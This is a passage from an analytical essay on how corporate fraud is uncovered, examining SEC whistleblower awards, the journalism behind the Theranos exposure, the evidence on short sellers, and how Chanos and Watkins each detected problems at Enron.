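In 2010 Congress created a similar reward for people who report violations of securities law. The whistleblower sends information to the SEC instead of suing, and the SEC decides whether to bring a case. According to the SEC, the person must come forward voluntarily, before the agency or certain other authorities ask about the matter. The information must be original, meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and it must lead to a successful action with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is 10 to 30% of the money the agency collects. An employee who tells only a supervisor or a journalist cannot claim an award.

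If an accountant's tip leads to a $10 million penalty and the company pays in full, the award would be between $1 million and $3 million. Since a 2020 rule change, the SEC presumes that it will pay the maximum 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and the whistleblower did nothing that counts against the claim. For larger awards, it considers how important the information was and how much the person helped. It may pay more to someone who first used the company's internal reporting system, although this isn't required. The award can be zero if the company has no money left. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower who had saved SEC staff a lot of time received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time it issued the order.

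Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may stop a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers only communication with the SEC, so it does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

The SEC's whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records more than $255 million for 47 people, of which about $98 million went to just two. In fiscal 2025 the total was a little over $60 million for 48 people, the lowest since 2017. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the following three months. Awards recovered later in fiscal 2026, and Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, gives a full-year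 total of more than $158 million in 65 awards, or about $2.4 million each.

For an employee deciding whether to report wrongdoing, the chance of an award matters as much as its size. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about 15% of those who received a final decision got an award. The average award was about $1.25 million. Someone with an average chance of success would therefore expect around $190,000, which is poor compensation for losing a career in finance. An insider with documents should have a better chance, since the denials include people whose information the investigators never used. But an insider also has more to lose than an outsider who sends in a theory about a company.

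A reward set as a percentage of the penalty could tempt an employee to wait while the fraud and the likely penalty grow. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It reduced another four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Smith's case at HealthSouth suggests that denying such people any award would lose some of the best-informed witnesses.

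### Rewards and false claims

Critics worry that rewards encourage people to make accusations in the hope of being paid. Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing the proportion of shareholder suits they had excluded as frivolous in health care and in other industries. They excluded 272 of 471 suits (58%) outside health care. They report 36.7% for health care, but their counts, 13 of 30, give 43%. The difference between 58% and 43% could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that rewards led to more weak cases.

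However, the test looks at the wrong kind of claim, because it uses class actions, which shareholders' lawyers file. People who might invent an accusation for a reward would file qui tam suits instead. A baseless qui tam suit may never lead to a class action, so it could be missing from the data. A direct test would compare how many qui tam suits fail when the possible reward is larger or smaller.

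The SEC's records show that its award programme attracts a lot of useless material, much of it from very few people. Of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 came from two individuals, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Only 11% of tips concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category that would include a case like WorldCom. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people that year.

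An agency pays a tipster only if it wins a case with the tip, so the main harm from false tips is the time staff spend reading and rejecting them. That leaves the same staff less time to find the tip from an accountant who has seen the false entries.

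## Journalists and the Theranos case

The SEC's rewards and protections do not cover an employee who goes only to a newspaper. But a reporter can piece together a story from several people who each know part of it, and check it against documents and other witnesses. A newspaper with lawyers can publish an accusation that would bankrupt an individual if the company sued. Its readers include regulators, customers and investors who can act on what it reports.

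### Original reporting and repetition

Most early press coverage of fraud only repeats what an analyst, auditor or lawyer has already alleged. Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, separated such stories from reporters' own investigations. He took 263 accounting frauds from SEC enforcement releases between 1987 and 2002 and searched an archive of nearly 8,000 publications for earlier allegations. The Columbia Journalism Review summarised his results in *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). Journalists had alleged the fraud before the company or the SEC announced anything in 75 cases, or 29%. Original reporting, mostly from non-public sources, accounted for just over 10% of the 263 cases, or fewer than two a year.

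Share prices fell by 12.6% on average when a story contained new information and hardly moved when it repeated an existing allegation. Herb Greenberg, the columnist who questioned 3Com's accounts, had five of the 75 cases, and no other reporter had more than one. He once noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices and rang the number, which belonged to a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while telling the public how well it was doing.

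Miller's figure for original reporting is close to the 9% of cases (20 of 216) that Dyck and colleagues credited to the media, but the definitions differ. Miller could count a story based on interviews with unnamed employees as original reporting, whereas Dyck and colleagues would have credited the employees. Miller's sample includes only frauds that the SEC went on to pursue, so it leaves out every story that accused an honest company. An SEC official said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. Some frauds may therefore be in the sample because a journalist wrote about them, which would inflate the press's share.

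Newspapers can still add a lot to a discovery that someone else has made. The Wall Street Journal won a Pulitzer Prize for its stories in 2006 and 2007 about companies that put false dates on stock options to make them more valuable. According to the University of Iowa's Tippie College of Business (2021), the newspaper based its investigation on a 2005 study by Erik Lie, a finance professor there, which found that a significant number of companies were doing this.

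### What happened when local newspapers closed

Local papers published 23 of Miller's 75 early stories. Many have since shrunk or closed, and *When the local newspaper leaves town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, uses the closures to test whether companies behave worse when fewer reporters are watching. It covers 33 daily papers that closed between 2003 and 2015, affecting 1,357 factories, shops, mines and other facilities belonging to listed companies. The researchers measured how penalties from federal agencies changed at each facility between the three years before the closure and the three years after, and compared this with the change at facilities in places that had kept their papers. Relative to those facilities, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

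Heese and colleagues infer that the violations became more serious, but their way of measuring may explain why penalties rose more than violations. Most facilities have no violation in a given year, so the researchers used the natural logarithm of one plus the number of violations, and of one plus the penalty in dollars. Going from no violation to one raises the first measure by 0.69, while going from no penalty to a typical one of $15,000 raises the second by 9.6. If 1.6 more facilities in every hundred had one violation and a typical fine each year after a closure, the first measure would rise by 0.011 and the second by 0.15, which matches both results without any fine getting bigger. The average facility has 0.16 violations a year, so the number of violations would rise by about a tenth, much more than the headline 1.1%.

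Heese and colleagues found that the rise in violations after newspaper closures was concentrated at large and much-covered companies and in counties with only one paper. A declining local economy might both close a newspaper and lead factory managers to cut corners, but it would not obviously produce that pattern. Violations also rose after closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers for reasons unrelated to local factories.

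The study is stronger evidence that local papers deter misconduct than that they discover it. If reporters had been finding most of these violations, recorded violations should have fallen when the papers closed, but agencies caught more. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety, and few resembled hidden accounting fraud. Local papers do sometimes expose such fraud. The Rocky Mountain News in Denver, which closed in 2009, broke the story of fraud at the telephone company Qwest a year before the SEC acted.

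### What reporters gain

Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who broke a fraud story had a byline in about 75% of cases, while many employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Within a year, the reporters had done somewhat better than peers in the same position at the same publication. After three years, 24% of the reporters had been promoted, compared with 22% of their peers, but only one of the 17 reporters (6%) had moved to a worse job, compared with 26% of their peers. If the reporters had faced the same 26% risk, there would have been about a 4% chance that no more than one of them moved to a worse job.

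The story may have protected their careers, but the researchers matched reporters by job and employer, not ability, and a reporter able to uncover a fraud was probably less likely to be demoted anyway. The average benefit of trying is also likely to be lower than this comparison suggests, because nobody tracked the reporters who spent months on a suspicion that came to nothing.

### Theranos before the first article

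Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run hundreds of blood tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Its own machine, the Edison, only ever ran 12 kinds of test, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), in which the appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani. Theranos ran its other tests on machines from other manufacturers, some of which it had modified. When important visitors came for a demonstration, staff let them believe that an idle Theranos device was analysing their blood, and secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines.

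Some business partners had reasons to doubt Theranos. A Pfizer representative thought its answers to technical questions were evasive, and Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008. Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that began offering the tests in 2013, scaled back its plans partly because so many customers still needed an ordinary blood draw. Both companies could protect themselves by doing less business with Theranos, and neither had much to gain by warning the public.

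A short seller could not profit from exposing Theranos either, because the company had no publicly traded shares to borrow and sell. It also made no quarterly filings like those Greenberg had read from 3Com. Even an SEC award would have been doubtful, because Holmes's 2018 settlement with the agency included a penalty of only $500,000, half the minimum that its reward programme requires.

Employees were in a much better position to see the problem. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung both worked in the company's laboratories and saw the Edison fail its quality checks. Early in 2014, Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's health department about how Theranos handled proficiency tests, in which an outside body checks a laboratory's accuracy. On 11 April he e-mailed Holmes to complain of doctored research and ignored quality failures. According to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew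 The Whistle On Theranos*, Balwani replied, belittling Tyler's mathematics and making a disparaging remark about his relationship with his grandfather George Shultz, a Theranos director.

Shultz had access, understood what he saw and was willing to speak, but his complaints did not stop the testing. Federal inspectors later found that the laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the Edison until 15 May 2014, a month after his e-mail.

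### From a blog to the front page

In December 2014 The New Yorker published a profile of Holmes. Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri with no connection to Theranos, read it and wrote on his blog that he would be sceptical of the company's claims until someone proved them. The post brought him into contact with the inventor Richard Fuisz and with Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, who also had doubts. Clapper then called John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed him for a series on Medicare fraud. Carreyrou had also found the profile odd, but has said he almost certainly would not have acted without the call, according to the laboratory news service Dark Daily.

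Doubts appeared in medical journals around the same time. In February 2015, John Ioannidis, another Stanford professor, pointed out in JAMA that Theranos had published almost nothing that other scientists could review. That spring the biochemist Eleftherios Diamandis questioned the supposed advantages of its tests in a clinical chemistry journal. These articles gave the doubts some scientific weight, but a company with a working machine and a secret to protect would also be likely to publish little. The tips that led to the exposure would probably have been passed on without these articles, since Clapper's suspicion came from the magazine profile.

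Clapper and his contacts had never worked in the laboratory, and Carreyrou considered their information second-hand. He looked for the laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, who had just left. Rosendorff was frightened and would talk only if the newspaper did not name him. Dark Daily's *Former Wall Street Journal Reporter John Carreyrou Reveals Ex-Theranos CLIA Laboratory Director* reports that Carreyrou later called Rosendorff his "first and most important source". Carreyrou needed Rosendorff's account to get beyond an expert's suspicion, and he needed other employees, including Shultz and Cheung, so that the story would not rest on one man's word against the company's.

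The Journal published its front-page article on 15 October 2015. Parloff (2015), who had written an admiring Fortune cover story about Holmes the year before, called it "deeply disturbing" in *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?* A former senior employee had told Carreyrou that in December 2014 Theranos was using its own technology for only about 15 tests, and three other former employees generally backed this up. Theranos dismissed them as disgruntled and threatened legal action. A week after the article appeared, it claimed it had been running more than 80 tests from finger-stick samples, nearly all with "proprietary technologies". That number may have included tests on commercial machines it had modified. The court's account gives 12 tests, which is much closer to the employees' figure.

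Under the rules that Dyck and colleagues used, this famous investigative article would probably not count as a media case, because it cited former employees and the credit would go to them. The best candidate for first detector, though, is Clapper, who had never been inside the company. Shultz had complained months earlier, but his complaints had not led anyone to expose the company.

### What the inspectors confirmed

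Carreyrou's evidence did not settle whether patients were getting wrong results. In *How Theranos Misled Me* (2015), Fortune writer Parloff judged it weaker on that point than on the company's exaggerated achievements. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, could enter the company's laboratories and demand the records.

Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, and its inspectors arrived unannounced that month, before the article came out. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) calls the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so the inspectors were doing a routine check and following up at least one complaint. They finished the on-site work on 20 November. They found that the laboratory failed five basic requirements and that its problems in hematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate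 jeopardy". *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reports that 81 patients had received hematology results without adequate quality control over six months.

CMS did not confirm everything the press had reported. Theranos pointed out that the agency had made no findings on several allegations, including that the company cheated on proficiency tests. The lack of a finding doesn't show that an allegation was false, only that the inspection did not corroborate it.

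The inspectors might have stopped the testing even if the Journal had never published. By mid-September, after a Food and Drug Administration official objected to the company's blood-collection tube, Theranos had already given up its own methods for all but one test. It did not tell the public, which learned of the change about a day after Carreyrou's first article. Cheung's complaint may not have been independent of the newspaper. Holmes's lawyers alleged that Carreyrou had prodded his sources to contact regulators. If he did, he helped bring about the inspection that confirmed his reporting.

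It took a two-and-a-half-year criminal investigation to show that Holmes and Balwani had deceived investors. The jury acquitted Holmes of the charges concerning patients, although several patients had testified, including a woman whose Theranos test had wrongly shown that she had HIV. Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, gives August 2027 as the date of the move.

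### Why other reporters missed it

Parloff's experience shows how a careful reporter can repeat a false claim. In June 2014 he wrote that Theranos offered 200 tests without a syringe. He had heard that some customers needed an ordinary blood draw and asked Holmes why. She said it helped the company handle the number of samples. This made no sense to him, and when he asked again he was told that the answer involved trade secrets. He left the exchange out of his story. The company had also shown him what looked like validation studies for scores of tests, but he lacked the expertise to judge them.

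Benjamin Mazer, then training in pathology at Yale, argued that early coverage would have been more sceptical if reporters had consulted pathologists. That is easier to say in hindsight, and an outside expert could not have seen the laboratory's records. But an expert could have told Parloff that Holmes's answer was suspicious, and Clapper became suspicious from a magazine article alone.

Theranos also used access to Holmes as a bargaining tool. In KFF Health News' *Reporter's Notebook*, a journalist preparing a story for NPR says a press officer asked whether other sources would be involved and hinted that, if so, Holmes might be unavailable. The journalist refused the condition and eventually got the interview, but others may find it easier to agree, because reporters who cover one industry for years need continued access to its executives.

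Companies can also lobby a reporter's editors, as Enron did when its executives flew to New York to meet with Fortune's, or go to court, as Wirecard did in its fight with the Financial Times. Large publications can best withstand such pressure. Of the 11 cases that Dyck and colleagues credited to daily news outlets, ten came from The Wall Street Journal or The New York Times, though insiders may also prefer to take their stories to famous papers. Even a wealthy newspaper can't fully protect its sources. Shultz later said he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

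The evidence on whether advertising influences coverage is mixed. Miller found no sign that it did for the companies in his study, according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*. But Heese and colleagues cite earlier research that found local papers, which depend heavily on local advertisers, wrote too favourably about local companies.

Miller found a clear bias in which companies the press chose to scrutinise. Theranos was an easy choice because it had a celebrated young founder, a valuation that reached $9 billion and a product anyone could understand. Clapper read about it in a New Yorker profile, which a little-known laboratory with the same faults would not have had.

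## Whether short sellers find fraud early and speed its discovery

Reporters tend to investigate famous companies, but a short seller can profit from any listed company whose shares are overpriced. Dyck and colleagues credited short sellers with between 5 and 22 of their 152 frauds, depending on how they classified investors who bet against a company without saying so publicly.

Even when short sellers aren't the first to expose a fraud, they might anticipate that it will come out, make it come out sooner, or keep the share price closer to the company's real value in the meantime. Evidence that they do one of these things isn't evidence that they do the others. For example, an investor who quietly bets against a fraudulent company and waits has anticipated the exposure but done nothing to cause it.

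### Short interest in the months before exposure

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, looked for evidence of all three. They studied companies that the SEC had disciplined for misrepresenting their accounts, and compared short selling with the date the public first learned of the problem. Like Miller's sample, theirs leaves out frauds the SEC never pursued.

Some kinds of shares always attract more short sellers than others, so a high level of short interest means little by itself. Karpoff and Lou therefore estimated the normal level for a company with similar characteristics, such as size and recent share performance, and subtracted it from the actual level. If investors have sold short 5% of a company's shares and the normal level is 2%, its abnormal short interest is 3 percentage points.

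Abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe. On the day of the revelation, the share price fell by 18.2% on average. The rise in short interest began too early to be explained by a leak shortly before the news. Its link with severity suggests that short sellers had some idea of how bad the accounts were, although the worst frauds may also be the easiest to notice.

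Studies seem to disagree about whether short sellers anticipate restatements. *Do Short Sellers Target Firms with Poor Earnings Quality?* (2004) reports that short sellers build up positions several months before a restatement and close them after the price drops. They bet most heavily against companies with high accruals, the part of reported profit not yet received in cash. Accruals rise when a company books sales its customers may never pay for, and anyone can calculate them from published accounts. But Drake, Myers and colleagues (2014), in *Short Selling Around Restatement Announcements*, found that short sellers respond to restatements and do not anticipate the date of the announcement.

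The two results are compatible, because Drake and colleagues looked at trading in the days around each announcement. A short seller who has spent months building a position has no need to sell more in the week before the announcement, and usually can't know that it is coming. A jump in short selling just before the announcements would have pointed to leaks from inside the company more than to skill at reading accounts. Drake and colleagues did find signs of skill afterwards. The restating companies that short sellers targeted most heavily had the worst returns over the next 40 trading days.

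All these studies look back at companies that turned out to have a problem, so an investor can't use them to judge how often short interest rises in the same way at a company whose accounts are honest but whose business is failing.

### Do they make exposure come sooner?

Karpoff and Lou also found that frauds with more short selling came to light faster, and they conclude that short sellers help to uncover misconduct. That may be right, but obvious frauds would produce the same pattern. If a company's reported profits are far out of line with its cash, short sellers will notice, and so will its auditor and the SEC. The fraud would then attract heavy short selling and end quickly even if short sellers told no one about it. Short sellers may also bet against a company because they have heard that a reporter or an investigator is already asking questions.

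The evidence on prices is a little more direct, since short sales tend to push prices down. Karpoff and Lou found that short selling dampened the price rise from false earnings, so people who bought during the fraud overpaid by less. Prices still fell by 18.2% when the fraud was revealed, so short sellers had not removed all of the excess.

One way to test whether short selling causes more frauds to be discovered is to make it easier at randomly chosen companies and see whether more frauds come out there. The SEC happened to run roughly this experiment. Since 1938 its "uptick rule" had stopped short sellers from selling a stock while its price was falling. If the last trade was at $28.05 and the best offer from a buyer was $28.00, a short seller could not accept it and had to wait for someone to pay $28.05. In 2004 the SEC ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and medium-sized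 American companies, by trading volume and picked every third one. It suspended the uptick rule and a weaker Nasdaq rule for those 986 companies from May 2005 to July 2007.

*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) compared the chosen companies with the rest. During the experiment, the chosen companies' discretionary accruals, the part of accruals that a statistical model doesn't predict from ordinary business activity, fell. These companies were also less likely to narrowly beat their earnings targets, which is often a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. Both measures returned to their old levels when the experiment ended.

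The third result, which matters most for the discovery of fraud, is that the chosen companies were more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the experiment. Easier short selling might also have deterred new frauds, and that drop could have hidden an improvement in detection, so it makes sense to look only at older ones.

### Trouble with the experiment

This isn't strong evidence, because the experiment apparently didn't increase short selling. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, rebuilt the list of companies from the SEC's own rules and followed their short interest from 2003 to 2007. During the experiment, short interest rose by 0.04 percentage points more at the chosen companies than at the others. The 95% range runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 points, so any effect was probably small. Share prices in the two groups did not diverge either.

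By then the rule restricted short sellers very little. It delayed a short sale by minutes, which hardly matters to someone who plans to hold the position for a year. The minimum price step had shrunk from 12.5 cents to one cent, and trading venues with about 40% of the volume in Nasdaq shares did not apply Nasdaq's version of the rule.

Fang and colleagues had a different explanation, which does not require any extra short selling. They argued that managers feared an attack and cleaned up their accounts in advance. Black and colleagues searched newspapers and letters to the SEC for signs of this fear. No company manager had written to object, and The New York Times reported that the news media had "virtually ignored" the plan to abolish the rule. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) mentions at least one piece of contrary evidence, a letter to the SEC arguing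 that many companies were worried about their share prices. Still, the supposed effects were largest in 2007, when managers had had two years to see that nothing was happening.

Black and colleagues then repeated the test of accruals, and in their larger sample the effect disappeared. Using Fang and colleagues' own data and code, they reproduced the published result, but it disappeared when they matched each company with one that had similar profitability in the current year instead of the previous year. This re-test concerns the accruals, so it does not directly refute the finding about older frauds. But that finding has the same gap, because if short sellers did not bet more against the chosen companies, it is unclear how they could have exposed more of them.

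Researchers have also used the experiment far too often. By March 2021 they had tested its effect on 434 outcomes, including investment, workplace safety and the way analysts round their forecasts, and had reported 219 significant effects. A significant result is normally one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. In 20 independent tests of a change that does nothing, the chance of at least one such result is 64%. Heath and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter standard for each new test of the same experiment, and only about a tenth of the outcomes met it. These included some measures of how much short sellers traded, but none of the size of their positions.

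Chance alone would give about 22 false positives in 434 tests, though, not 219. Either some of the effects were real, or researchers' choices of sample and method favoured positive results. *The Road to False Positives* (2024), a follow-up to the work by Black and colleagues, points to the second explanation. It re-examines ten of the studies with one simple method and reproduces none of their main results.

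The experiment provides little evidence either way on whether short sellers speed up discovery, because it left short positions unchanged and so could not have tested the idea. The case for an effect still rests mostly on Karpoff and Lou's correlation and on examples in which a short seller published evidence that others then confirmed.

### Why a short seller would publish

Short sellers pay to borrow shares, so waiting for a fraud to collapse costs them money. Suppose an investor sells $50,000 of shares short, the price stays level for 19 months, and it then drops by 18.2%. She makes $9,100 on the shares, but if the lender charges 10% a year, she pays about $7,900 in fees and keeps only about $1,200. If she can persuade the market of the fraud after one month, the fee is about $400 and she keeps about $8,700. Most large companies' shares cost much less than this to borrow, but shares that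 many people want to bet against can be expensive.

A short seller also has reasons to keep quiet. The economist Lamont points out in *Go Down Fighting* that publicity may attract other short sellers, who compete to borrow the same shares and drive up the fee. The lender can ask for the shares back at any time. If she can't find another lender, she has to buy shares at that day's price. When many short sellers have to do this at once, their purchases push the price up further. *How Can Bad News Increase Price* examines these "short squeezes" at companies that short sellers have publicly attacked. A squeeze can ruin her because her losses have no upper limit, so it makes sense to build the position in secret and publish only when it is complete.

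Once a short seller has bet against a company, she has an obvious interest in being believed, which makes people suspicious of her claims. Jim Chanos, who bet against Enron, and the investors who bet against Wirecard all had to overcome this suspicion. To do so, short sellers have to give readers evidence they can check, such as a company filing or a photograph of an empty factory. This is the main way their work can help expose a fraud, because a reporter or regulator can use the evidence without trusting the person who supplied it.

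### Companies that fight back

Solv-Ex, a company that said it could extract oil cheaply from tar-laden sand, shows how a company may fight short sellers. Short sellers called it a fraud. In February 1996 Solv-Ex wrote to shareholders suggesting they ask their brokers for their share certificates, which would prevent the brokers from lending the shares to short sellers. Within three weeks the share price rose from $24.875 to $35.375, so an investor who was short 1,000 shares lost $10,500 on paper. Solv-Ex also hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller. It went bankrupt in 1997, and in 2000 a court ruled that it had defrauded investors.

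Lamont collected 327 episodes of this kind, involving 266 companies, from news reports and press releases between 1977 and 2002. Slightly more than half were hostile statements, usually accusing short sellers of lying. In the others the companies sued, asked the authorities to investigate, or tried to stop shareholders from lending their shares. Over the following year the companies' shares trailed the market by an average of 2.34% a month, or roughly a quarter over the year if compounded.

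These companies' shares continued to lag, by an average of 1.48% a month over three years. The companies would blame short sellers for the decline, but if short sellers had pushed the shares of sound businesses below their real value, other investors could have bought them cheaply and the price should have recovered. Many of the companies also turned out to be frauds. Officials from three companies testified against short sellers at congressional hearings in 1989. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of them with fraud, and the SEC found that the third had made materially false statements.

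Lamont's results are better evidence of overpricing than of fraud. He does not count how many of the 266 companies had lied, and an honest company's stock can be overpriced. His sample also leaves out threats that never reached the press, as when a short seller receives a lawyer's letter and drops the subject.

### False and misleading reports

A short seller can also profit from a false report if enough people believe it for a few hours, a practice critics call "short and distort". In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. On average, the share price fell and then sharply recovered. The Japan Times (2022) reported that unusual trading in stock options preceded the posts. Some options gain value when a share falls, so a person who bought them before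 publishing could sell them before the price recovered.

Mitts puts the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion. He argues that this can continue because authors who lose readers' trust through repeated false accusations can start again under a new pseudonym. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of his paper, describes how he matched these articles with similar ones published under real names to separate the effect of the pseudonym from that of bad news.

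A recovery in price does not prove that a report was false, because readers may panic at a true report and sell more than the facts justify before reconsidering. Financial Advisor's *Hedge Funds Ensnared in Expansive DOJ Probe Into Short Selling* mentions concern about the effect of "earnest research" that surprises the market. The total is also small per attack, averaging about $12 million, or 0.2% of the value of a $5 billion company. Someone would have to check the claims in the 1,720 articles to learn how many were dishonest. Mitts does not oppose short selling and told reporters that "it's important to have bears".

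Individual cases can be just as hard to judge. *Short Activism* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes an October 2016 article in which someone calling himself Aurelius alleged that directors of Banc of California had ties to an imprisoned con man. The bank's shares fell 29%. Its internal investigation found no evidence of wrongdoing, but that is weak evidence of innocence because the bank was investigating itself.

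Companies seldom win such disputes in court. Reuters' *Short & distort?* reports that cases against short sellers are rare because the law protects free speech and because companies hesitate to invite scrutiny from regulators. Pseudonyms make it even harder to sue, which helps liars but also protects honest critics from the kind of retaliation Solv-Ex attempted.

### Short sellers since 2024

In July 2024 American prosecutors charged Andrew Left, who published his research under the name Citron, with securities fraud. They alleged that he announced price targets for shares while planning to close his own positions almost at once, and that he hid his dealings with hedge funds. Left denied the charges, which mainly concerned what he told readers about his own trading. A short seller could therefore face a similar charge even if the report was accurate about the company. A short seller who feels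 obliged to keep a position open after publishing is also exposed to the risk of a short squeeze for longer.

Hindenburg Research, known for its reports on the truck maker Nikola and the Indian conglomerate Adani, closed in 2025. Its founder, Nathan Anderson, said that no particular threat had led to his decision and described how much of his life the work had taken up. The closure removed one of the few firms that regularly published detailed accusations under its own name, though a single closure is weak evidence of whether this kind of short selling is still profitable.

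American investors must disclose a holding of more than 5% of a listed company, but no equivalent rule makes short sellers identify themselves to the public. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that would require large investment managers to report their biggest short positions to the agency every month. It planned to publish only a total for each company. An appeals court sent the rule back in August 2025 because the SEC had not properly considered the combined economic effects of that rule and a related one on share lending. The European Union requires investors to disclose publicly any net short position that reaches 0.5% of a company's shares. This lets other investors see who is betting against a company, but it also lets the company identify short sellers it could sue.

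## Enron and Wirecard

Investors were betting against Enron a year before it collapsed, and against the German payments company Wirecard more than ten years before its collapse. They rightly suspected that something was wrong, but they couldn't show exactly what it was from outside the companies.

### What Chanos read in Enron's filings

Enron, based in Houston, traded natural gas and electricity. On 20 September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal that Enron and other large energy traders recorded the forecast profit on a long-term contract as soon as they made the deal. If a trader expects a contract to bring in $10 million a year for ten years and discounts future money at 8% a year, it can report a profit of about $67 million immediately. If it then cuts the forecast to $8 million a year, it has to subtract about $13 million from its reported profit,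 and managers may be tempted to sign new contracts to make up the loss.

In October 2000 a friend mentioned the article to Jim Chanos, who ran Kynikos Associates, a New York short-selling firm. Chanos later told a U.S. House committee that he started with Enron's 1999 annual report, which showed that it earned about 7% before tax on its capital. He estimated that the capital cost Enron closer to 9%, so it was losing about $2 a year on every $100 of capital even while it reported profits. Kynikos began selling the shares short in November 2000.

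The filings also mentioned deals between Enron and partnerships run by one of its own executives. Chanos and his staff read these footnotes "over and over again" and could not work out how the deals affected Enron's finances. Senior executives were selling their shares, and Enron was telling analysts that its new business of trading telecommunications capacity could be worth $20 to $30 a share, although shares in that industry had already crashed. All of this was public, but none of it proved fraud, because honest companies can also earn poor returns and make foolish forecasts.

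In January 2001 Chanos began inviting Wall Street analysts to his office. Several admitted that nobody could really analyse Enron, and one called its profits a "black box", yet they went on recommending the shares. Chanos blamed the fees Enron paid their banks. The Texas Observer (2002) reports that one research firm, John S. Herold, was more sceptical and valued the shares at no more than $53.20. In February Chanos presented his case to other investors at a conference, and short interest then began to rise.

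Chanos also told Bethany McLean, a reporter at Fortune, about Enron. In her March 2001 article, "Is Enron Overpriced?", McLean reported that even people who followed the company closely could not say how it made its money. She did not accuse Enron of fraud. Kynikos increased its bet against Enron in August, when Jeffrey Skilling resigned as chief executive after only six months, citing personal reasons.

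Chanos gave this account after the collapse, when it reflected well on him, but anyone can check the filings he cited. His wider claims are less reliable. He told the committee that short sellers or financial journalists had exposed almost every major fraud of the previous ten years. But Dyck and colleagues credit the two groups together with at most 42 of their 152 cases.

### What Watkins saw from inside

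Sherron Watkins, an accountant who had once worked for Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, went to work for Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, in June 2001. Her job was to estimate what Enron would gain or lose by selling assets. Enron had protected some of these assets through contracts with entities called Raptors, which promised to cover the loss if the assets fell in value. But the Raptors relied on Enron's own shares to pay. By August the assets and the shares had both fallen in value, and the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million, which they could not fully pay.

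Watkins told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that a company may never use its own stock to create a profit or avoid a loss. In 2000 Enron had reported $500 million of revenue from these contracts, which offset an equal loss on the assets. Within weeks she understood the arrangement, which Chanos had been unable to work out from the footnotes. Colleagues knew about it and explained it to her without concern, because they believed that Andersen and the law firm Vinson & Elkins had approved it.

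She thought she would lose her job if she confronted Skilling or Fastow, so she did not. On 14 August, when she learned that Skilling was leaving, she wrote anonymously to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. Three days later she took her concerns to one of Enron's lawyers, who asked how she could "possibly be right" when two such firms had approved the deals. She also consulted a former mentor at Andersen. On 22 August she met Lay for just over half an hour and gave him her memos.

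Watkins asked Lay not to have Vinson & Elkins investigate, because the firm had worked on the deals. Enron used the firm anyway, and the terms of the inquiry ruled out second-guessing the accounting. On 15 October its lawyers reported that the problem was essentially one of appearances. Fastow had tried to get Watkins fired and had taken her computer. By the end of August, Lay, a company lawyer, the head of human resources and someone at Andersen had all heard her concerns, which were still not public.

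### October 2001 and the question of credit

On 16 October Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, most of it connected with the Raptors. Over the next few days Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller of The Wall Street Journal tied the losses to Fastow's partnerships and used an internal partnership document to report how profitable one of them had been. The SEC asked Enron for information on 17 October and opened a formal investigation on 31 October. On 8 November Enron restated its accounts back to 1997, which removed $586 million of profit. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

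Congressional investigators released Watkins's memos on 14 January 2002, six weeks after the bankruptcy, so the memos cannot have started the exposure. Dyck and colleagues looked for the "initial force" behind each scandal, and Weil's article appeared almost 11 months before Watkins wrote to Lay. Chanos doesn't qualify under their short-interest rule either, because he made his first bet after the article came out.

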